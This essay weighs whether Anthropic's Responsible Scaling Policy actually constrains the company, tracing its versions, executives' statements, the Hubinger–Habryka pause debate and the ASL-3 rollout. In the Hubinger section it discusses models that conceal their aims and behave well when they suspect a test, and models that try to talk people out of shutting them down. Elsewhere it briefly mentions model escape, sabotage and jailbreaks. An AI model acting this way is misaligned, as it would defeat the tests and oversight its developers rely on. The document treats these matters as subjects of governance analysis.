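# How Anthropic's leaders and staff argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy binds the company

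## What the policy is and how Dario Amodei presented it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models, will manage catastrophic risks from its own models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI. Anthropic published the first version of the policy on 19 September 2023, out of concern that a commercial model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, or to act on its own in ways its developers never intended. In that version, Anthropic (2023) called an event catastrophic if it was on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, an AI model directly caused it, and it would not have happened otherwise.

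### Rules, tiers and tests

The policy began as a set of if-then rules. If a model showed a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic would not deploy it or train stronger models until the matching safeguards were in place. Deployment measures guard against a customer or employee who gets the model to help with an attack. Containment measures guard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers a thief could use to run a copy) and against a model that escapes during internal use. Anthropic has to delay the release if deployment measures are missing, and delay training if containment measures are missing.

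Anthropic arranged the safeguards in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), borrowing loosely from the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In version 1.0 they looked like this:

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers, rules on use, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
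| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no deployment until expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) finds no risk of catastrophe |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained any ASL-3 model | Not yet written |

The threshold for autonomy was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to gathering resources and surviving without human help. Anthropic counted what a model could do after further tuning and tooling that cost less than 1% of what its training had cost.

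The policy depends on the company noticing a dangerous ability in time, so it also set a testing schedule. Anthropic was to test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms, and at least every three months. The tests were designed to trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model reached the dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one test, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the three-month interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also dropped the fixed buffer, saying that the science of evaluation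 could not support a precise figure.

The October 2024 revision also changed the vocabulary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines an ASL as a set of safeguards, and a capability threshold as the level of ability at which Anthropic must move to a stronger set. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another covered models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. The revision also gave the company some leeway if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once. In that case, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

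### Nine versions

Anthropic (2026) lists the versions up to 3.3 on its policy page, and the document itself adds one more:

- 1.0, 19 September 2023: the original rules and tiers.
- 2.0, 15 October 2024: capability thresholds, longer testing intervals, less prescriptive safeguards.
- 2.1, 31 March 2025: a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the threshold for AI research splits in two.
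- 2.2, 14 May 2025: sophisticated insiders drop out of the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand.
- 3.0, 24 February 2026: a complete rewrite, with regular published risk assessments called Risk Reports.
- 3.1, 2 April 2026: a clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause.
- 3.2, 29 April 2026: new powers over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.
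- 3.3, 26 May 2026: a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- 3.4, 8 July 2026: another revision of the AI research threshold, and tighter limits on which staff see unredacted Risk Reports.

Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment, Anthropic's promise to stop training or delay deployment whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest, since Zinner (2026) still used it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article dated 12 November.

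### What "binds" can mean

Anthropic's leaders and staff have defended the RSP as a real constraint on the company. That claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

- The text states a condition and a consequence. Version 1.0 plainly did: Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. Scaling here means making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better algorithms. A rule can bind in this sense and still go unobserved.
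- Outsiders can enforce it. That would take a regulator, a court or some other body with the power to stop Anthropic against its will. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, called the RSP a "voluntary framework".
- Staff and budgets move because of it. The question here is whether people at Anthropic do safety work that they would otherwise have skipped or put off. When the company wrote in 2023 that it expected the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints", it was talking about effort, investment and planning.
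- Changing it is costly. A company that can rewrite a rule as soon as the rule pinches is not under much constraint. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text with a list of differences. With eight revisions in under three years, the procedure itself can hardly be the main cost. If there is a heavy one, it lies in lost trust among employees, customers and governments.

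The sections below test the defenders' claims against all four.

### Amodei at the UK summit

Amodei made the case for the policy in prepared remarks at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023, about six weeks after version 1.0 came out. He said that the computing power used for AI was growing eightfold a year and that general improvement followed fairly reliably, but that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He asked the audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain the ability to fire a rocket boost. He argued that developers therefore needed to check often for dangerous abilities and decide beforehand what to do if they found one. He credited the idea of such policies to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group.

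The if-then rule was the core of the speech. If a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, Amodei said, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until certain safeguards exist. The rule is binding in the sense that it states a condition and a consequence, and it fairly describes what version 1.0 contained. Amodei did not use the word "pause" in the speech, though Anthropic used it freely elsewhere. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the RSP's "most notable aspect".

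Amodei said an ASL-3 model must never give out information that raises the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, even when world experts and AI engineers work together to extract it. He expected meeting this standard to require research breakthroughs. ASL-4 would apply, roughly, once models became capable of near-human autonomy or became the world's main source of some serious security threat. At that level, Anthropic would probably need to understand in detail what goes on inside a model to make an "affirmative case" that it is safe.

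Amodei told the summit that Anthropic must rigorously define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company dropped that promise in version 2.1 of the policy, at the end of March 2025, and activated ASL-3 in May. Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and it promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new rule may well be more sensible, but Anthropic was able to adopt it shortly before the original promise fell due, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy binds because it is difficult to change.

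Amodei next said that he had spent 10–20% of his working time on the RSP for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the ASL system, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. That is roughly one to three working weeks for Amodei and six or seven for the co-founder. He presented this as a signal to employees that the leadership was "firmly committed to responsible scaling at the frontier". The claim concerns staff and budgets, and it is weak evidence even about those. It shows that senior people took trouble over writing the policy, which is compatible with the policy changing a great deal or very little afterwards.

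Amodei went further on deadlines. He advised other companies to turn the contents of such a policy into product and research requirements, and to make clear to staff that missing an RSP deadline could delay both model training and product releases. At Anthropic, he said, the teams for security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) had to hire much faster to stand a reasonable chance of having ASL-3 measures ready when ASL-3 models arrived. Here too the policy is binding in the sense that it moves staff and budgets, but this depends on the if-then rule, because a late security team can delay a product only if the company is prepared to hold it back. Amodei gave no hiring figures, and the later record is a better test of whether the deadlines had this effect.

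Amodei described the RSP as a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which "ultimately is accountable" to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He said that an officer responsible for compliance already reported to the Trust and that a whistleblower policy would follow before ASL-3. This is the closest the speech comes to describing enforcement by outsiders, since the trustees hold no financial stake. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's corporate structure, and the arrangement gives no government or member of the public power over the company. The board's involvement also makes the policy harder to loosen, because a chief executive who wants to do so needs the directors' approval. The Trust has less say, since version 3.4 requires the board to consult it but not to get its consent.

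Amodei acknowledged that this was not enough. He called RSPs a prototype for regulation, "not intended as a substitute", and described Anthropic's as a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect in many ways. He hoped that companies would improve on one another's policies in a "race to the top" and that governments would turn the best elements into testing and auditing regimes. He thus conceded that outside enforcement was missing but expected it to come, and it partly has. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The RSP itself did not become law for Anthropic, which deals with SB 53's own thresholds in separate compliance documents.

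### Kaplan in the Senate, and Amodei in 2025

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained the policy to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, a month after the summit. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" work on training stronger models if scaling outran the company's ability to comply. The words "implicitly" and "temporarily" soften the commitment a little, but Anthropic had used the same sentence when it announced the policy in September.

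Kaplan focused more on how the pause would change incentives. He argued that Anthropic has a commercial reason to put staff and money into safety research, because it wants to train its next model and the rule blocks that until the safeguards work. While it waits, it can use its strongest existing models for that research. If every leading developer adopted the same rule, competition would push them all to solve safety problems. But a company could also clear the way for its next model by relaxing the requirement, so the incentive favours safety work only if relaxing the requirement would hurt the company more than meeting it. Kaplan also argued that safety research needs the most capable models, and that "excessive caution" could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic might therefore find a long pause hard to accept.

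By 2025 Amodei could point to other companies that had followed Anthropic's example. In February, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement in which he welcomed the safety and security plans of more than 16 AI companies and noted that the RSP had been the first policy of its kind. He argued that governments "need to enforce the transparency of these plans" and make it easier for third-party evaluators and others to measure dangerous capabilities. He was asking for outside enforcement of disclosure, so a company under such a law would have to show its plan but could still have a weak one.

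The following month he gave the RSP as an example of Anthropic's seriousness in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he says that Anthropic was the first company to commit to such a policy and that the others followed within months, and adds, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well". The previous October, Anthropic had admitted to some small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late. The larger problem with his claim is that in March 2025 all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, so the company had not yet had to choose between holding back a model and breaking its commitments.

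Amodei thought the choice might come that year. He said ASL-3 begins when an unskilled person can follow a model's instructions to do what now takes a doctorate in virology, which would raise the number of people able to cause such destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. He acknowledged that the "if" half of the rule rests on imperfect tests. Researchers and government institutes can probe a model before release, but "there's no way to be sure" what it can do until a million people are using it. He was more relaxed about the "then" half, saying Anthropic had "a story" for deploying ASL-3 models safely by removing a narrow range of dangerous abilities without spoiling the product. He did not mention the possibility that the safeguards might not be ready in time.

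## Evan Hubinger's argument that the policy is a conditional pause

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, addressed the problem of late safeguards less than four weeks after version 1.0 of the policy came out. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that a policy of this kind already is a pause, with one condition for starting it and another for ending it. He disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, so the essay is better evidence of what a drafter thought the policy was for than of whether it would work.

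### The case in the essay

Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development, and an open letter had asked for one of at least six months. Hubinger welcomed the pressure but thought the campaigners had no coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what would end it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into their RSPs. Even people who want a permanent stop could ask for an RSP with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

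One reader answered that a pause should end when scientists understand much better how to build very capable AI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody can yet turn that into a test, the reader argued, so a call for a pause has to stay vague. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Hubinger's plan, because he did not specify the most important condition.

Hubinger's next premise is that an RSP's strictest conditions are easier to accept because they apply only to future models. He expected companies and governments to be "much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". He is probably right that this makes a company more likely to sign. But once the dangerous model exists, a pause would mean sacrificing present value. The company has a model it could sell and its rivals are selling theirs, so it has the same reasons to refuse a pause that made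 one unrealistic in 2023. If it can also rewrite the rule, the fact that the promise was easy to make is a reason to doubt that the company will keep it.

Hubinger did not expect voluntary promises to be enough indefinitely. *RSPs are pauses done right* proposes that companies adopt RSPs first and governments then turn them into law. He thought governments were good at handling an industry in which 80% of the companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20% were pressing on without them, because the remedy is obvious. He also thought early commitments could help even if they had gaps, because each political success brings more influence and makes the next one easier. Only Anthropic had published an RSP at that point. The plan still needed other companies to follow, some assurance (such as an external auditor) that they ran their tests properly, and governments willing to make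 the rules compulsory.

### What a model could do and what it would do

The plan also depends on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation checks whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself and keep running without human help. Hubinger used the term "safety evaluation" for a test of when a model would actually try, such as whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

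Hubinger thought companies could already run capabilities evaluations reliably, given careful engineering and fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on the dangerous task so that a low score is less likely to reflect reluctance rather than inability. But nobody had a reliable way to test what a model would choose to do. A model that was hiding its aims could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act otherwise.

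A company has to show that a model would not try to take control from humans only once the model might be capable of doing so. Hubinger wanted companies to admit openly in their RSPs that nobody yet knew how to show this, and to leave a gap for later research to fill. He hoped to fill it with evaluations based on understanding, in which a company studies the inner workings of its model closely enough to rule out deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while concealing other goals). A company that could not do this would have to stop scaling and move its resources into interpretability until it could. Hubinger described this as one way things could go well, and said he did not expect it to happen by default.

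Hubinger's confidence in capabilities evaluations now looks misplaced. Readers objected at the time that testers would have to draw out a model's abilities as skilfully as anyone who later obtained it, and Hubinger replied that the problem should be solvable. Anthropic later dropped its fixed testing buffer, and Amodei admitted in 2025 that tests before release cannot settle what a model can do. Both suggest that the readers were right. Hubinger also thought it mattered little which dangerous abilities a company measured, because most of them should improve together. Another reader pointed out that a company eager to pass would suppress the tested abilities, which would then no longer indicate how strong the others were.

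### The comments of October 2023

Hubinger made stronger claims later that month, in comments under *We're Not Ready*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic. A reader had complained that the RSP did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or what would allow it to carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the core of Hubinger's answer in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Hubinger called the conditions "very clear", quoted Anthropic's bolded sentence about pausing, and told the reader that they evidently had not read the policy. He also wrote that "the security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own", and that Anthropic had promised to develop conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it got there. He granted that the safeguards then in the policy were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

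A hypothetical case under version 1.0 shows what he meant. Anthropic is training a model, and in a scheduled test it completes half of the tasks on the autonomy list, which makes it an ASL-3 model. The security team needs another four months to ensure that non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic has also not yet defined ASL-4.

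On paper, training stops, then resumes after four months if the security team has finished and Anthropic has written its definition of ASL-4. Release may take longer because the model must also pass expert red-teaming, which Anthropic anticipated in version 1.0 would take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Outside analysts at GovAI read the old policy the same way.

Yet Anthropic could follow its procedures to the letter and never pause, for any of three reasons:

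- The safeguards arrive in time. The security team sees the model coming, finishes four months earlier, and there is nothing to wait for. Defenders regard this as the policy working, since the threat of a pause is what makes the team hurry. From outside, it looks exactly the same as a company meeting a standard that was never demanding.
- Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed the threshold. The company designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results, and a phrase such as "substantially increase the risk" leaves room for argument. The October 2024 revision narrowed this route by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic, but the company still decides what counts as proof.
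- Anthropic amends the policy. It can move the threshold, change the safeguards or remove the consequence, and Anthropic's record of amendments shows that by February 2026 it had done all three. It loosened the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3.

None of these amendments proves that Anthropic was dodging a pause. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold it set when it knew less. But a written condition can bring about a pause only if all three routes are closed, and Hubinger's comments addressed only the first, and only when he was pressed.

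### Whether a checklist can cause a pause

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, disagreed with Hubinger. He argued that the security conditions were a list of tasks that Anthropic had chosen, knew how to do, and could complete whenever it liked. The work would be expensive, but he could imagine no situation in which Anthropic wanted to continue scaling and was unable to, which is what he took a pause to mean. He compared the conditions to OpenAI's promise to spend a large share of its computing power on alignment research while training its next model. That promise was also expensive, he argued, but nobody would call it a conditional pause.

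Hubinger replied that Anthropic had to finish the security work before it had an ASL-3 model, so the company would have to wait if that work wasn't done in time. He agreed that this was a fairly weak commitment on scaling, but argued that a model only just at ASL-3 posed little danger if kept in-house. He accepted that, because ASL-3 had no upper limit, a great deal depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4.

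Hubinger is right that a list of tasks can cause a delay, because security work takes months and spending more cannot always speed it up. But Habryka's objection identifies a real weakness, because a company can complete a list of tasks with money and effort. A requirement to show that a powerful model would not act against its developers might delay the company for years, however much it spent. Only that kind of requirement could produce the long pause that campaigners wanted, and version 1.0 had merely promised to write such a requirement.

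Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would lead Anthropic to pause. He and Habryka agreed to put the question to a market, and Habryka opened *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them …* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The market would resolve "yes" if the commitments delayed scaling by at least one month. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the outcome together, consulting a list of outsiders if they disagreed. One commenter thought this bar was too low, because Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on. The commenter put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5%.

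Another person asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. The answer was that the market would settle as "no" unless the new commitments were roughly stronger across the board, since the originals "did indeed not really matter". An earlier snapshot of the market put the chance of a pause at 21%. It later fell to 11%, and Mowshowitz reported it at about 0% on 1 April 2026, although models had improved quickly in the meantime.

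That figure counts against Hubinger's forecast, but it is weak evidence of whether the policy had any effect. Only about 30 people took part in the market, and Hubinger had noted that Anthropic might not announce an internal pause. The market would also settle as "no" if the threat of a pause had made the security team finish early, which is the outcome the policy's defenders hoped for.

A reviewer commenting on *RSPs are pauses done right* at the start of 2025 found the essay mostly reasonable in hindsight, but raised a different objection, that voluntary RSPs were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought that only RSPs backed by international regulation might deserve to be called "pauses done right". The reviewer also thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would have a reasonable RSP in the time available, since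 even Anthropic had not yet written its ASL-4 requirements, and doubted that the EU had enough leverage over technology companies to make its AI Act last.

Hubinger answered that he had stressed regulation "about as strongly as is possible", since his plan has governments stepping in near the start. The reviewer accepted this but still wanted the essay to say explicitly that voluntary RSPs would not be pauses done right. The plan does include regulation, but a reader who remembered only the title and the contrast with "nebulous" pause campaigns would have thought better of Anthropic's voluntary policy than the plan justified.

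### The exchange of February 2026

When Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0, Habryka quoted the 2023 comments as evidence that the company had broken a promise. Hubinger replied that he had been answering someone who said the RSP did not make its conditions clear, and that it did make them clear. He said he had not commented on the separate question of whether Anthropic might later change those conditions. He added that his case for RSPs had always depended on their turning into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he thought people should give the case less weight, and version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

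Habryka answered that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they did not, they would change the policy. In his view, a promise that one can change at any time is not a commitment. He imagined telling a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy commits it never to share private messages, then using an amendment clause a week later to send them to strangers. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the old RSP was "obviously unworkable" and that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should answer for them. The philosopher Robert Long thought the two men disagreed mainly about the word "commitment", but added that anyone who had used the word should either have fought the change or now take responsibility for the decision to break the commitment.

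Hubinger's defence covers only part of what he wrote in 2023. The reader had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause. In the same thread, Hubinger said that Anthropic "has already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances" and that there was a reasonable chance it would pause. Those are claims about how the company would behave, and the clarity of the document does not support them. When a reader had warned in the comments on his own essay that companies might reinterpret their promises when it counted and press ahead, Hubinger had called this a serious concern and a reason for more public scrutiny.

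Hubinger's claim about the text is accurate for version 1.0 up to ASL-3, for which the policy set a trigger and a consequence. It does not extend to models capable of takeover, because Anthropic had not yet written the conditions for them. As he said, the security conditions alone could have caused a pause, but there is no public sign that they did.

The prediction about regulation came half true. Mowshowitz counts the California and New York laws among the RSP's successes. Under the EU's code of practice, developers go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, which leaves much of the judgement to them. None of these appears to contain the strict requirement in Hubinger's plan that a developer stop until it can show that it understands its model. Without that requirement, the title of his essay does not fit a policy that Anthropic can amend, and he nearly concedes this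 when he advises giving RSPs less weight.

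## Whether the policy drives safety work and who checks compliance

Anthropic's defenders have argued since 2023 that the RSP can change how the company works even if the company never has to stop, because staff hurry to avoid stopping. That year, Amodei told the UK summit that missed safety deadlines could hold up products. This argument is easier to test than Hubinger's prediction of a pause, since any such effect should be visible in staffing and finished safeguards.

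### What staff said the policy did

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came out in May of that year, eight months after version 1.0. It summed up the policy as five commitments:

1. Publish a list of "Red Line Capabilities" (later versions call them capability thresholds), which would make a model too dangerous to store or release under ASL-2 safeguards.
2. Test models for these abilities, and treat a model as having them if the tests cannot show otherwise.
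3. Build the ASL-3 safeguards, check that they work, and pause training or deployment if necessary until they are ready.
4. Before doing anything that needs ASL-3, publish the next set of red lines, which would call for ASL-4.
5. Set up checks on all of this, with oversight by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic said that the policy had given structure to arguments about timelines and headcount, and had led staff to discuss projects that might otherwise not have come up. About 8% of employees were working on security or something close to it. The security team had found the RSP's targets especially useful for deciding what to do first and for motivating changes to how colleagues worked, such as requiring another person's approval for access to model weights and making that access temporary.

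The 8% of employees working on security in 2024 does not show that the RSP caused the hiring. Anthropic gave no earlier figure for comparison. It expected the share to grow because its models were becoming more valuable to attackers, which would be a reason to hire security staff under any policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the staffing needed for ASL-3 security at roughly 5–10% of employees, and the company was already within that range in 2024.

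The May 2024 post also defended Anthropic's practice, which it soon gave up, of trying to state in advance which test results would show an intolerable risk. Anthropic argued that such commitments "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", though it accepted that the resulting thresholds might be crude. It also admitted that parts of the original policy were ambiguous, and warned that very specific requirements were unlikely to last where the research was unsettled.

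Five months later, version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons are sensible, but the change left more to the judgement of executives who also want to release the model. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling out the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had promised when it launched the previous one.

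Ten days after the May 2024 post, Nick Joseph, a co-founder who was then head of training, told a podcast run by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours that safety teams were now "under the same pressure as our product teams", because Anthropic could earn nothing from an ASL-3 model until it could deploy it safely. He liked that the policy made those teams' success the measure, rather than their effort or spending. About once a week, someone on a safety team asked him when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on a model reaching a certain capability and nobody could predict the date. The plan for training Claude 3 had depended on the model's test results, and the company had to run the tests partway through training.

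Joseph had to schedule training around the tests, and his specific, first-hand account makes it hard to believe that the policy had no effect on anyone's work. He was less persuasive on whether the pressure would last. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Anthropic might one day need security that nobody knew how to build, and would then weaken the policy to avoid waiting for years. Joseph answered that the company should pause and put all its effort into safety and security. He could not imagine anyone successfully arguing that Anthropic should set the RSP aside to make money. He said he would refuse if a manager told him to ignore the policy, and that his own team would refuse if he passed the order on.

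That kind of loyalty protects the policy from a manager who wants to break it, but much less from leadership that changes it through the proper procedure, as happened in February 2026, because loyalty to the RSP then means following the new version. Joseph said that people should lose trust in Anthropic if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought silly and that added risk.

The co-founders made similar claims in a conversation that Anthropic filmed and published in late 2024. The LessWrong post *Anthropic leadership conversation* gives excerpts with the speakers' names. Tom Brown compared the RSP to the US Constitution and called it "the holy document for Anthropic". Amodei said that if any part of the organisation was out of line with the company's safety values, the RSP would block it from doing what it wanted. For the same reason, Chris Olah thought the RSP aligned every team's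 incentives with safety. Another speaker mentioned watching Mike Krieger, who ran product, give reasons for not shipping something yet.

Kaplan was more cautious. He said the others were describing what had excited him about the policy at the start, but that making it work had been "much harder and more complicated than I anticipated", with a large grey area between clearly safe and clearly dangerous models. That grey area matters for the argument about incentives, because a team fears a block only if it expects the company to find that a model has crossed the line.

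Brown's comparison to the U.S. Constitution also supports the RSP less than he intended, because a single board cannot vote to amend the Constitution and the U.S. president does not have the final word on what it means. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, extended the analogy to the courts and Congress, and said the company was learning that it needed similar structures around the RSP.

The person who posted the excerpts would agree with the claims about incentives only if the RSP were stronger, and doubted that the policy mattered to most staff as much as the founders suggested. One commenter proposed asking employees what would trigger a pause under the policy, what the company would then have to do, and whether the policy had affected their work. Their answers would be better evidence than the founders' impressions.

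### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first faced a hard test of the policy on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It said that it had ruled out every earlier model crossing the policy's threshold for help with weapons, but could not do so for Opus 4. Under the policy, that was enough to require the stronger safeguards, even though the company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore applied the rule as it had said it would, although doing so was somewhat of a burden and it might have argued that the evidence was unclear.

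The safeguards were substantial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists classifiers that guard the model's conversations, controls on which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the defences, threat intelligence and "a number of noteworthy security controls". Most of these follow plans the company described in May and October 2024. In May it said it would scale up research on classifiers and check users' prompts, the model's answers and whole conversations. A year's preparation for a threshold that no model had yet reached is what one would expect if the policy was working as a forcing function.

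Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. He says the RSP made Anthropic more robust against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) than it would otherwise have been. On security he reports mixed results. The jailbreak claim is the more useful of the two because it is about what would have happened without the policy, which cannot be inferred from staffing figures. Outsiders cannot check it. But Karnofsky was arguing for a rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, so he had no need to exaggerate the old policy's achievements, and he gave it less credit on security.

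The difference between the two results is unsurprising. A few teams can build and test a classifier, and it is fairly easy to see whether a jailbreak works. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that ASL-3 security meant changing "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". A company also may not learn for a long time that someone has stolen its weights.

Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 security standard just before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic defined sophistication by access. Employees count as sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that process model weights, or can ask for temporary access, however little they know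 about stealing data. The standard still covered the risk from employees with no such access.

In the changelog, Anthropic gave two reasons for narrowing the requirement. The first was that the weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The second was that the threat from models that automate research involves sabotage by the model itself, which mostly does not depend on stolen weights. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one employee who stole the weights and published them would give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely. Even so, the company narrowed the requirement a week before announcing that it had met it, and the threat of a delay is very unlikely to have driven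 work that was no longer required.

### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

Less than two months before the activation, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to define ASL-4. Whether it had done what it promised anyway depends on which wording of the promise is used.

- The May 2024 post promised a new set of red lines, with tests for them. Version 2.1 did set higher thresholds, for help to state weapons programmes and for a dramatic speed-up of AI progress. On this reading Anthropic had done much of the work.
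- Wiblin understood the promise to cover the responses as well as the capabilities. He put it to Joseph that Anthropic would have to pause training on an ASL-3 model until it had worked out both, and Joseph did not correct him. On this reading Anthropic fell short. Anthropic wrote that it expected the weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards and planned to say what those were "in a future update". For the research threshold it said that security would have to keep out state-level thieves, at a minimum, and that it also expected to need a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models.

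The first reading gives defenders a fair answer to the charge that ASL-4 was missing. It does little to support the argument about daily work, which depends on teams knowing what they have to build. A security engineer could not have planned two years of work from the ASL-4 entries in version 2.2. Anthropic kept a weaker promise, to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

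### Safety goals without the pause commitment

Version 3.0 offers a partial check on whether the threat of a pause drove safety work. It replaced that threat with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026 with "moderate confidence", was to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

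If publishing a date is enough to get such work done, the pause commitment may have mattered less than Joseph and Olah thought. But Anthropic chose the goal, already had a technical approach in mind, and graded its own result. The goal also concerned jailbreaks, the area where the old policy had worked best.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had by then dropped its general promise to make such pauses, so the decision reflects its leaders' judgement more than the force of the old rule.

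### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Someone has to decide whether the company is keeping to the policy. Since version 1.0 that has been the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose listed duties have changed only a little:

| Duty | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | Proposes updates to the board as needed | Proposes updates as needed |
| Models | Approves relevant training and deployment decisions, based on capability and safeguard assessments | Approves relevant development and deployment decisions, based on risk assessments |
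| Contracts | Reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy | Same |
| Resources | Oversees implementation, including the allocation of enough resources | Same |
| Complaints | Receives and deals with reports of possible non-compliance | Same |
| The board | Promptly tells the board about non-compliance that poses material risk | Not listed; the company itself must tell the board when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk |
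| Interpretation | Makes judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Same |

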